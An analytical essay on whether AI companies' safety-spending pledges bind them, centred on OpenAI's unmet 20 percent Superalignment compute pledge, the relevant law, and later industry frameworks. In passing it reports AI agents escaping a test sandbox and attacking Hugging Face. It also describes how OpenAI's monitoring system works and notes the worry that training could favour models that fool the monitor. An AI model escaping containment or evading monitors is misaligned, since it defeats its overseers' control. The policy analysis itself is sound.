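A safety pledge has the same weakness. A developer may make one to attract safety researchers, reassure governments or persuade rivals to slow down. Once the researchers have joined and the rivals have slowed down, the developer could gain more by using the chips it pledged to safety for its next model than by keeping the pledge.

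*Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009), the working paper behind the 2010 review *Commitment Devices*, defines a commitment device more narrowly, as an arrangement that makes some of a person's future choices less attractive to help that person carry out a plan they might otherwise abandon. The definition excludes arrangements that aim to influence other people, so a safety pledge meant to slow down rivals fits Schelling's idea better. The paper also points out that the terms of an arrangement don't reveal why someone made it. A company that mainly wants good publicity gets most of it on the day it announces the pledge.

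A pledge is a promise, which distinguishes it from a forecast, a signal or a norm, although one announcement can be several of these at once. A company that says it expects to spend a third of its research budget on safety has made a forecast, and it breaks no promise if it spends less. Hiring 200 safety researchers is a signal of a company's current priorities, but it doesn't commit the company to any level of spending next year. A norm is a shared expectation. If every other developer spent a tenth of its research budget on safety, one that spent 2 percent would face criticism even if it had promised nothing.

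### What a binding pledge needs

A pledge binds a company only if it specifies an act, others can see whether the company has done it, breaking the pledge would hurt the company, and the pledge is hard to rewrite.

A dispute over an OpenAI model shows what happens when the promised act is unclear. OpenAI's safety framework called for extra safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model in that category, and a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused it of omitting the safeguards. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It had explained this reading in the safety report it published with the model. The company was therefore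 interpreting its own promise when a strict reading would have been most inconvenient.

"A third of research spending" is at least as open to interpretation. For instance, unless the pledge names a period, a company could spend nothing on safety this year, promise two thirds next year, and say the average is a third.

Outsiders also need to see the spending. Larsen and Dean want audited disclosures based on a log of every computing job, including who ran it, on which chips, for how long, and whether the results feed into training. AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the jobs. The auditor would also have to look for chips missing from the log, because a company could hide or misreport some of its compute.

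Bryan and colleagues distinguish *hard* commitments, which carry economic penalties for a breach, from *soft* ones, whose penalties are mainly psychological. In their example of a hard commitment, a runner named Rachel agrees to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks during a ten-mile training session. On the road, she thinks the benefit of running, *B*, is smaller than its cost, *C*, so she would walk without the contract. With it, she runs if *B* + 1,000 is greater than *C*.

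The same reasoning applies to a company that considers only its own finances. If it would gain *G* by using its safety compute for something else, and would have to pay a penalty *P* with probability *q*, it keeps its promise when *q* × *P* is greater than *G*. If it would gain $2 billion and the chance of having to pay is one in four, the penalty has to exceed $8 billion.

Even a large penalty achieves nothing if the company can cancel the promise first. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with new rules in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns to hold OpenAI to its charitable mission, called it a watered-down version of the company's older Preparedness Framework. For example, it lacks the older framework's promise to stop further development of a model that reaches a critical level of ability in certain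 dangerous fields. OpenAI has kept the Preparedness Framework and says it is still the foundation of its approach. But the company wrote the new framework for the regulators, so the stronger promises in the older one are harder to enforce.

### Whether keeping the promise helps

A pledge can meet all these conditions and still be a bad idea. Bryan and colleagues point out that Rachel may know better how hard running is once she is on the road, because she may have forgotten beforehand how much it hurts. If so, the contract makes her worse off, either by keeping her running or by costing her $1,000 if she walks. John's *When Commitment Fails* presents evidence that people frequently choose the wrong commitment contract for themselves.

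A developer that pledged a third of its research budget to safety might learn after a year that its safety teams can use only a fifth of the budget well. Keeping the promise would then waste money or encourage the company to relabel other research as safety work. Or the developer might find that its models keep escaping from test environments, and that it urgently needs security engineers whose work doesn't count as research. In either case, the company could make its models safer by spending less than a third on safety research.

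A company that simply wants its chips back can also say that circumstances have changed. One way to judge this claim is to ask whether the company could have foreseen the change when it made the pledge. It might not have foreseen a shortage of useful safety experiments, but it could have foreseen a rival pulling ahead, since fear of that was a reason to make the pledge binding. A well-written pledge would therefore list its exceptions and let someone other than the company's managers decide when an exception applies.

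### A company that falls behind

A hypothetical developer spends $12 billion a year on research, nearly all of it on compute, and has pledged a third to safety. A year later it is two months behind a rival. Moving the $4 billion safety budget to capability research would raise capability spending from $8 billion to $12 billion a year. If progress scales with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, the company would progress 22 percent faster and catch up in about nine months. Its managers think catching up is worth $2 billion. They call the transfer a loan, but the safety team would get its compute back only after the company had built the more powerful models that the safety research was supposed to make safe.

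If the pledge is only a blog post, the managers can move the chips the same day. Contract law usually doesn't enforce a promise made to the world at large for nothing in return. The main legal risk is that the post misled people, because US law bans deceptive business practices. A company that advertises a one-third share while spending a tenth is making a false claim about its current spending. A company that meant its promise but later changed its mind and announced the change is much safer. The law therefore gives the managers a good reason to disclose the loan but little reason to forgo it.

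The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on deception. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order against further ones, with fines for breaking the order. Ruberry (2026) reported in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that the FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic became public a day after technology leaders signed the White House accord. Washenko (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* that the FTC then subpoenaed both companies. The investigation concerns possible harm to consumers, so a broken spending promise would probably be relevant only if it had misled customers.

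State law could be more expensive. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI assured the public it was testing its models securely while it failed to follow its own policies. According to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, OpenAI responded that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs has brought a similar case and also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

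If the California court accepts Bonta's argument, the state could use it against a company that lied about its safety budget. California's unfair competition law allows fines of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person misled. If the company misled a million customers, the maximum fine would be $2.5 billion, more than the managers expect to gain. But the state would have to show that the claim was likely to deceive customers, and few customers choose a chatbot because of its maker's research budget.

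### Boards, contracts and investors

If the board had adopted the one-third share as a resolution, the managers would need the directors' permission to spend less. The directors might refuse, but they could also repeal the resolution at their next meeting. Courts rarely second-guess directors who make an informed decision in good faith.

OpenAI's directors face tighter limits. When the company restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a rule that its directors may consider only its mission, not investors' profits, when they make safety and security decisions. The non-profit that controls the company has a safety committee that can halt the release of a model. The committee's chair has testified that it formally requested a delay twice. *Not For Private Gain* notes, however, that OpenAI has never explained publicly which decisions count as safety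 and security. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee could block a transfer of chips. In September 2026, the chair was the non-profit's only director who did not sit on the company's board.

The company could instead write the share into its safety researchers' contracts. A contract is enforceable only if each side gives something, and the researchers would be giving their work. Bryan and colleagues note that even a peppercorn is enough. If the company took the researchers' chips, they would struggle to prove a financial loss while still drawing their salaries, and courts seldom order an employer to provide equipment. The contract could set a sum for the company to pay if it broke the promise, but American courts generally refuse to enforce a sum far above the likely loss. The researchers could also agree to waive the promise, and any who own stock in the company would have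 a financial reason to do so, because they would profit if it caught up with the rival.

One advantage of putting a pledge in a securities filing is that lawyers and finance staff would insist on records to support any figure in it. When a company first sells shares to the public, investors can sue over an important false statement in the registration document without proving that the company intended to deceive them. But the statement must have been false or misleading when the document took effect. A company's lawyers would probably write that it "currently intends" to spend a third on safety, and warn that its plans may change.

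Investors also sue to recover losses, and they have none if the loan helps the company catch up and its shares rise. If the company is a public benefit corporation, like OpenAI and Anthropic, Delaware law also lets shareholders who care about safety sue directors for failing to balance profit against the company's public purpose, provided their stake is large enough. But that purpose is so general that a court would have little reason to interpret it as requiring a one-third share for safety.

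If a law required the share, neither the managers nor the board could cancel it, although they could lobby to change the law. A court could order the company to return the chips, and defying the order would be contempt of court. If the only penalty were a fine smaller than the company's $2 billion gain, the company might still break the law.

### California's SB 53

California has a law that makes some voluntary safety promises enforceable. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it.

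The framework has to cover ten subjects, such as how the company tests for dangerous abilities and protects unreleased models from theft, but research spending isn't one of them. A company could voluntarily add a pledge to spend a third of its research budget on safety, and the attorney general could then try to enforce it. Because the law defines a framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risk, a court might first have to decide whether a budget share counts as one.

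SB 53 does little to stop a company from rewriting its promises. The developer in the example could remove the share from its framework, move the chips, and publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law sets no standard for the justification, so the company could say that it needed to keep up with a rival.

The fines are also small. A violation costs at most $1 million, or 0.05% of what the managers expect to gain. Even if a court counted each day of a nine-month loan as a separate violation, the fines would total about $270 million. An earlier version of the bill had a maximum of $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. Lawmakers also dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee.

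SB 53 makes a secret loan riskier than an open one. It bans materially false or misleading statements about a company's compliance with its framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can report violations to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate against them. These employees might be the first to notice missing chips, but the law might not cover other researchers, for example those who study how models reason.

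Only the attorney general can sue for the fines, so a clear promise can go unenforced if that office doesn't act. OpenAI promised in its Frontier Governance Framework to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by mid-September 2026 the company had not published tiers for any of its major releases since then, including GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project called this a violation, while OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. Checking whether a company has published its risk tiers is far easier than auditing whether it has spent a third of its research budget on safety.

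### Reputation and resignations

Losing customers and staff may hurt a company more than these fines. If the developer in the example has revenue of $40 billion and the broken promise drives away one customer in twenty, it loses $2 billion a year, as much as it hoped to gain. Safety researchers would notice without an auditor that their experiments had stopped, and rivals would be happy to hire them. Bryan and colleagues observe that soft commitments seem more common than hard ones, although economists have little satisfactory theory to explain them.

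AI companies have a poor record of keeping similar promises. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cited a review by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. The review found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they came close to certain red lines. Concern for their reputations may have delayed or limited these retreats, but it didn't prevent them. When all the leading companies retreat, customers and researchers who object have few better alternatives.

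Resignations are also hard for outsiders to interpret. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack on Hugging Face, but the timing alone doesn't show whether he was unhappy with the company's safety work. People who leave often can't discuss confidential budgets. They are also likely to be the ones who would have argued hardest against the next cut, and once enough of them have left, managers can truthfully say the safety team has more chips than it can use.

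## OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute

OpenAI made the best-known spending pledge of any frontier developer on 5 July 2023, almost sixteen weeks before the scientists' call for one third. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" to the problem of keeping control of *superintelligence*, meaning AI much smarter than people. Journalists, US senators and OpenAI's own researchers have since questioned whether the company kept the promise, so the case is a good test of whether a spending pledge binds a developer.

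### The wording

The announcement introduced Superalignment, a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI expected training on human feedback to fail once people could no longer follow what a model was doing. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human researcher, test it for hidden faults, and run it on a huge scale to work out how to align more capable systems.

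The plan depended on compute. Leike told Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that it is much easier to add AI researchers than human ones, because a company only has to buy more chips. Some of the team's other ideas also worked better with more compute. For example, if a program can explain what one part of a model is doing, researchers with enough chips can run it on every part of the largest model.

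OpenAI set a goal of solving the main technical problems within four years, by mid-2027, and admitted that it might fail. It stated the promise of compute twice, in slightly different words. At the start of the announcement, it introduced the team and dedicated the 20 percent "to this effort". Further down, it dedicated the compute to the *problem* "over the next four years", called the team its main research bet, and said it expected many teams to contribute. It also described the new team's work as an addition to its existing safety work on current models, which included work on misuse, bias and disinformation.

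### Four readings of 20 percent

The phrase "secured to date" limits the promise to a fixed stock of compute. Leike confirmed this in an August 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. The stock included everything OpenAI could use at the time or had ordered, so chips it ordered later would not count. A listener had asked whether capability research might grow much faster than the alignment budget. Leike thought this was the wrong comparison. He cared that OpenAI would be investing far more than three times as much in alignment as before.

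It was still unclear how much computing a fifth of that stock meant. A member of the team, or someone close to it, told *Fortune* that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the figure. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* that the promise could have meant 20 percent a year for four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year at first and most of the compute in the fourth year.

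Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of computing a year, and the company's total compute was 100 units in the first year and then grew 2.5-fold a year, to 250, 625 and about 1,563 units. The growth rate is an assumption. The table shows the units the promise would provide each year, with the share of that year's total in brackets.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total units |
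|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of one year's computing, spread evenly | 5 (5%) | 5 (2%) | 5 (0.8%) | 5 (0.3%) | 20 |
| The same amount, mostly in the last year | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.4%) | 1 (0.2%) | 17 (1.1%) | 20 |
| A fifth of the July 2023 chips for all four years | 20 (20%) | 20 (8%) | 20 (3.2%) | 20 (1.3%) | 80 |
| A fifth of all compute every year | 20 (20%) | 50 (20%) | 125 (20%) | 313 (20%) | 508 |

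The third reading fits the wording best, because a company that sets aside a fifth of its chips for four years gets a fifth of their output in each of those years. Even under this reading, safety's share of all compute would fall from 20 to 1.3 percent. A fifth of all compute every year would provide about 25 times as much as the first reading, but the promise covered only compute "secured to date."

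OpenAI's compute has probably grown faster than the table assumes. If it quadrupled every year, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2024 and 2025, the amount promised under the first reading would be only 0.3 percent of the total by the third year. Counting chips on order makes the promise somewhat more generous. If half of the secured chips had not yet arrived, the promised amount would be twice as large a share of the compute OpenAI was running at the time.

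Many people took the promise to be larger than it was. Wiblin told listeners at the start of his interview that OpenAI would give the project over 20 percent of its compute. The South China Morning Post described the promise as 20 percent of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include chips it had yet to buy.

A fifth of all compute would have come close to what the scientists later requested. In Gan's illustrative split, research takes 55 of every 100 units of compute. Twenty units for safety would be 29 to 36 percent of research compute, depending on where the extra units came from. Five units for safety would be about 9 percent, and this share would shrink every year.

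### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after ten months. Six people familiar with its work told Kahn that it had never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute for projects that came up between the company's quarterly compute budget reviews, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned the team down.

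According to Kahn's sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. A year earlier, Leike had told Wiblin he was fairly confident that the team could get even more than the promised compute if it had a good plan for using it.

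Leike complained publicly when he resigned. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]* reproduces his posts of 17 May, in which he wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, and that over the previous few months his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Because Leike led the team and made the complaint under his own name, it is valuable support for the anonymous accounts. But he gave no figures, and his team could have struggled for compute even if OpenAI had kept its promise.

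Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever, who had voted to fire him, never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. The pledge depended heavily on Sutskever's standing in the company if the five are right, but if the other source is right, OpenAI had failed to build the pledge into its budgets even while he was there to defend it.

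The team got only about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware, according to the technology newsletter Tech Brew's summary of an April 2026 investigation by *The New Yorker*. If this is a share of the July 2023 stock, the team got between a fifth and two fifths of what an even 5 percent a year would have provided, and at most a tenth of what 20 percent of the chips would have provided. Old chips also do less computing per hour, so if the figure counts chips, the team's share of actual computing was even lower.

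If OpenAI had planned to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, which ends in July 2027, the team would still have received one or two percent at first. The early shortfall alone therefore doesn't prove that the company broke its promise.

There was a good technical reason to provide most of the compute late. Leike told Wiblin that he didn't think any of the existing methods was ready to run at scale. A team that plans to build an automated researcher and then run many copies of it will need most of its chips after it has built one. But it also needs some chips for earlier experiments, and one of Kahn's sources said that the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. OpenAI also disbanded the team long before the fourth year, and it never announced who would use any compute it had planned to deliver later.

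### OpenAI's answer

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike on X. They thanked him and wrote that the company had to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. By Kahn's account, they put much more emphasis on testing models then in development than on theoretical work to make future, more powerful ones safe. The 20 percent was meant for the theoretical work.

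On 22 July 2024, five members of the US Senate (2024) asked Altman whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment of "20 percent of its computing resources". If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was giving to safety research. They cited the original announcement but left its words "secured to date" out of their question.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company was still keeping its promise. NDTV described the promise as 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources for safety-related research over multiple years, but Kwon's letter referred to the resources that OpenAI "had secured". He wrote that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team, and Altman made the same point on X. Kwon didn't tell the senators how much compute OpenAI had used for safety so far or when it would use the rest.

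He had a point about the team. In the 2023 announcement, OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute, and Leike told Wiblin that the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". Leike imagined that his researchers might invent a method and that another team, better at running things on a large scale, would use much of the compute. The small allocation to Superalignment therefore doesn't show how much compute OpenAI used on the problem as a whole.

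But Kwon also changed the purpose of the compute from aligning superintelligence to AI safety in general. In 2023 OpenAI had described its work on misuse, bias and other problems with current models as separate from the new effort. If it later counted that work towards the 20 percent, it was relabelling work that the original promise didn't cover.

Relabelling would have made the promise very easy to keep. Under the first reading in the table, OpenAI owed 20 units over four years, out of a total of about 2,540. A company that gave 0.8 percent of its compute to safety work of every kind would provide that much without raising that share. Under a broad enough definition of safety work, OpenAI could even count the costly monitoring that Constantin reported in 2026. Kwon's statement may therefore be literally true, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI did any extra safety research.

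Altman was vaguer with *The New Yorker*, saying that OpenAI would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", according to Tech Brew. When the magazine asked to interview researchers who worked on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." The representative may not have recognised the term, since OpenAI's researchers could do such work under another name. Neither remark shows whether OpenAI provided the compute it had promised.

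### What outsiders can't check

OpenAI has never published how it divided its compute among its teams. It also didn't say in its announcement how many chips it had secured by July 2023, so even an outsider who knew how much compute the company used for alignment couldn't calculate the percentage.

People familiar with the Superalignment team were well placed to know what it received and which requests OpenAI refused, but they probably knew less about what other teams were running. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Some of them may also have spoken to *The New Yorker*, so the two reports may not be independent, although the magazine also had internal documents. Together with Leike's complaint, the reports are strong evidence that the team was short of chips, but much weaker evidence about OpenAI's total spending on alignment.

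The pledge may also have done some good, though nobody can say how much compute alignment research would have received without it. Leike said that it would far more than triple OpenAI's earlier investment in alignment. If he was thinking of 5 units a year, the earlier level was below 1.7 units, so a team that got 1 or 2 units could have had more or less than alignment researchers had before. OpenAI also used the announcement to recruit machine-learning experts, some of whom might not have come otherwise.

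The case also does not show whether the 20 percent of compute would have been well used. The team published its experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, but OpenAI disbanded the team before it could try its larger plans.

### Why the pledge didn't bind

To be binding, a pledge has to specify an act that outsiders can check, carry serious consequences if broken, and be hard to rewrite. OpenAI's pledge fell short on all three, but its worst fault was that it didn't specify how much compute was due each year, so managers could refuse every request in 2023 and 2024 and still say that the compute would come later.

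The growth of OpenAI's compute also gave managers a reason to delay. In the example, 20 units are a fifth of the company's compute in the first year but only 1.3 percent in the fourth. An even schedule would provide 1.25 units a quarter. If managers approved only 0.25 units a quarter for three years, they would owe 17 units in the last year, about 1 percent of the compute they would have by then. At each budget meeting, they could reasonably conclude that the promise would take a smaller share of their compute if they waited. But OpenAI wanted the problem solved within four years because it thought superintelligence might arrive that decade.

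Staff could see the shortfall, but OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged them from warning anyone outside the company. Departing employees who refused to sign would lose shares they had already earned, and OpenAI could take back the shares of those who signed and later criticised it. Altman wrote in May 2024 that he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

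OpenAI lost staff and drew bad publicity over how it treated safety. Besides Sutskever and Leike, at least six safety researchers from various teams left within a few months, and one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Vox that he had gradually lost trust in the company's leaders. But not all of them left over compute, and the bad publicity came after the team had gone without its chips for months. Leike had told Wiblin that "nobody forced" OpenAI to make the pledge, which he took as a sign that it was serious. The pledge carried no fine or contractual penalty, so nobody outside the company could make OpenAI keep it.

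OpenAI never had to withdraw the pledge, because Kwon could broaden its purpose in a letter. The announcement gave no outside body the power to reject such a change. Within the company, the Superalignment researchers had the strongest claim to the compute, but by the time Kwon wrote the letter, OpenAI had moved the roughly 25 who remained to other teams.

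## How other developers and governments responded

OpenAI is the only frontier developer known to have promised a fixed share of its resources to safety. No other company is known to have publicly accepted or rejected the scientists' call for one third. The call named no companies, so no particular company had to respond. Developers have mostly offered safety policies, tests and reports instead, and occasionally a fixed sum of money.

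On 25 October 2023, the day after Bengio and colleagues published their paper, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a fund for outside safety researchers. The companies and several philanthropists gave a little over $10 million in total. Anthropic alone spent more than forty times as much on compute and infrastructure that year. The companies probably timed the announcement for the Bletchley summit a week later, and they didn't present it as a reply to the scientists.

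### Developer by developer

Anthropic has come closest to describing its safety share. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI risks, informing the public about them, and arguing for regulation. He gave no figure. "Efforts" can include staff time and policy work, so his statement is compatible with the company's estimate of 6 percent of research compute, though someone who read only the essay would probably guess a higher number.

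Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a web page about its voluntary commitments, lists risk reports every three to six months, tests by government institutes and a policy that ties safeguards to a model's abilities. Anthropic gives dollar amounts for other causes, including a four-year, $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation and an initial $150 million for a fellowship that will place 1,000 people at non-profits. It may well spend more than these amounts on safety research, perhaps as much as $240 million a quarter on compute alone, but it has not promised to maintain that spending.

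Evan Hubinger, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, went further than the company when he proposed in an online discussion requiring developers to spend at least a set percentage of their compute on safety research. He states on his profile that his posts don't represent Anthropic's positions.

Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company tests for and how it will respond if a model has them. Demis Hassabis, the company's co-founder and chair, endorsed Amodei's essay within hours, writing that the direction was correct and the details needed working through, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Neither the framework nor the endorsement includes a fixed share of research spending for safety.

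LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when his fellow prizewinners made their requests, thought they exaggerated the danger. This was the closest Meta came to a rejection, but it was his own opinion and not a budget announcement. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 commits the company to stop developing a model that poses a critical risk the company can't reduce, but it doesn't set a share of research spending for safety. Microsoft's framework, published the same month, doesn't set one either.

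xAI, the maker of Grok, is now part of SpaceX. It has a published risk management framework too, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Mowshowitz claimed in August 2026 that the company had no safety team at all. If he was right, even a 5 percent share would have been hard for it to use well, because it would first have had to hire people to do the research.

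Leading Chinese developers have made similar promises. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, joined the international company commitments made in Seoul in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments on matters such as safety teams and testing. None of these developers is known to have responded to the Oxford statement, although it came out in Chinese as well as English. Berkowitz observed in September 2026 that nobody in China shared the American executives' second thoughts about speed.

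### Resources in the collective promises

Companies have also jointly promised to do safety work, usually at a government's request, without committing to a set amount.

| Text | Who signed | Resources promised |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies, then eight more in September | Investment in cybersecurity and priority for research on societal risks |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first | "Sufficient resources" to carry out the commitments |
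| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Most leading Western developers, but not Meta | Staff, money and compute appropriate to the risks |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies | No stated amount |

The clearest spending promise in the 2023 commitments was for security. Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) lists it as investment in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insider threats, which protects a company's own property as well as the public. The companies also promised to prioritise research on the risks AI poses to society, such as bias and loss of privacy, but a company can claim to do that at almost any level of spending. O'Brien and Miller, reporting for the Associated Press when the first seven companies signed, noted that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies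 accountable.

In Seoul, the companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to assign "sufficient resources" to carrying out their commitments, so the amount required depends on what each company committed to do. A company that skips a promised test because it has no spare chips has not provided enough, even if it spends a third of its research budget on safety. But a company that promises few tests needs few resources, and the clause does not require research into problems that nobody yet knows how to test for.

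The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI is the closest thing to a public rule on safety spending. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Its safety chapter requires senior management to oversee the resources given to the people responsible for managing large-scale risks, including staff, money, information and compute. These resources must be appropriate to the risks from the company's models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

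"Appropriate" is a stricter standard than it sounds if a regulator checks compliance carefully. An official could ask how many evaluators a company employs, how long they waited for chips, and which tests they dropped. The answers might reveal a neglected team that a company-wide percentage would hide. But the official has no number to compare them with, so the company can defend any budget that covered the work it planned. The clause also concerns the risks of a company's own models, so a developer could probably comply without funding long-term research on controlling much more capable ones.

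The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is two pages long. Its title refers to "super intelligence", which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it, as did Musk for xAI and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Microsoft did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the controls must cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and keep models from breaking into other systems, and that the board committee must make sure the company fixes any problems it finds.

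All of this costs money, but the money pays for supervising existing models. A company could meet every term with good monitoring software and a competent auditor, without researching new safety methods. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and could discuss a common safety share at those meetings.

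### Laws and bills

Neither the AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires developers to spend a fixed share of their research budgets on safety. Developers' proposals for US federal law don't appear to add such a requirement. OpenAI published one in June 2026, the same week as a bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes OpenAI's first proposal as a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Copying SB 53 into federal law would therefore not create a spending requirement.

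Amodei outlined his own ideas for a law in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for frontier development as a whole. None of them sets a minimum for safety research. Two would limit how fast capabilities advance, and the other three would help outsiders find out how dangerous the models are.

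### OpenAI's monitoring in 2026

In August 2026, a month after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training and announced a much larger system for monitoring its models. Small detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who should stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

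OpenAI's monitoring system covers all tool use by its Astra model, as well as training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the work being monitored, counting only the compute for running models. It didn't disclose how much of its total compute that was, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If the monitored work used 30 of every 100 units of the company's compute, the monitors would add 6 units, or 5.7 percent of the new total, and if it used 10 units, they would add 2.

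The figure happens to match the 20 percent OpenAI promised in 2023, and an OpenAI employee who posts as roon joked, "superalignment achieved". But the new 20 percent is an estimate of how much compute one safeguard uses. If OpenAI's engineers made the monitors four times as efficient, the share would fall to 5 percent without the company breaking a promise. The compute is also used to run monitors rather than for research, apart from whatever OpenAI learns from operating them.

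More monitoring can create a need for more research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked what happens when a monitor catches a model misbehaving during training. If the company discards that attempt and carries on, training may favour models that are better at fooling the monitor. Micah Carroll, answering for OpenAI's side, said that many details still had to be worked out and that the team was trying to be careful. Finding out how to respond safely to detected misbehaviour is a research problem, and a company could spend a great deal on monitors without solving it.

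In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research as well as to the new monitors. Outsiders can't tell from this how much compute moved or how the company divided it between the two uses, and Altman didn't promise to maintain the change.

OpenAI had selfish reasons to act. Joshua Saxe, whose comments Mowshowitz quotes, argued that no company wants to train models that break out of their test environments and expose it to lawsuits. Mowshowitz accepted much of this but still gave OpenAI credit for taking expensive measures. If Saxe is right, the extra spending could shrink again once the models stop causing visible trouble, and a pledged share would matter most then.

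### Amodei's case for using extra time

Amodei proposes that developers slow down and use the extra time for safety. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. He wrote that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways worth studying. He believes that one or two extra years before AI becomes critically powerful could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent them on alignment.

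Developers can partly make up for a lower safety share by taking more time. In Gan's model, 18 months of research at 5 percent of compute produce about 1.55 units of safety knowledge, and another year at the same share brings the total to 2.58. To reach that total in 18 months, the developer would have to raise its share to about 27 percent. The comparison covers only what researchers learn, not the extra months in which people use risky models.

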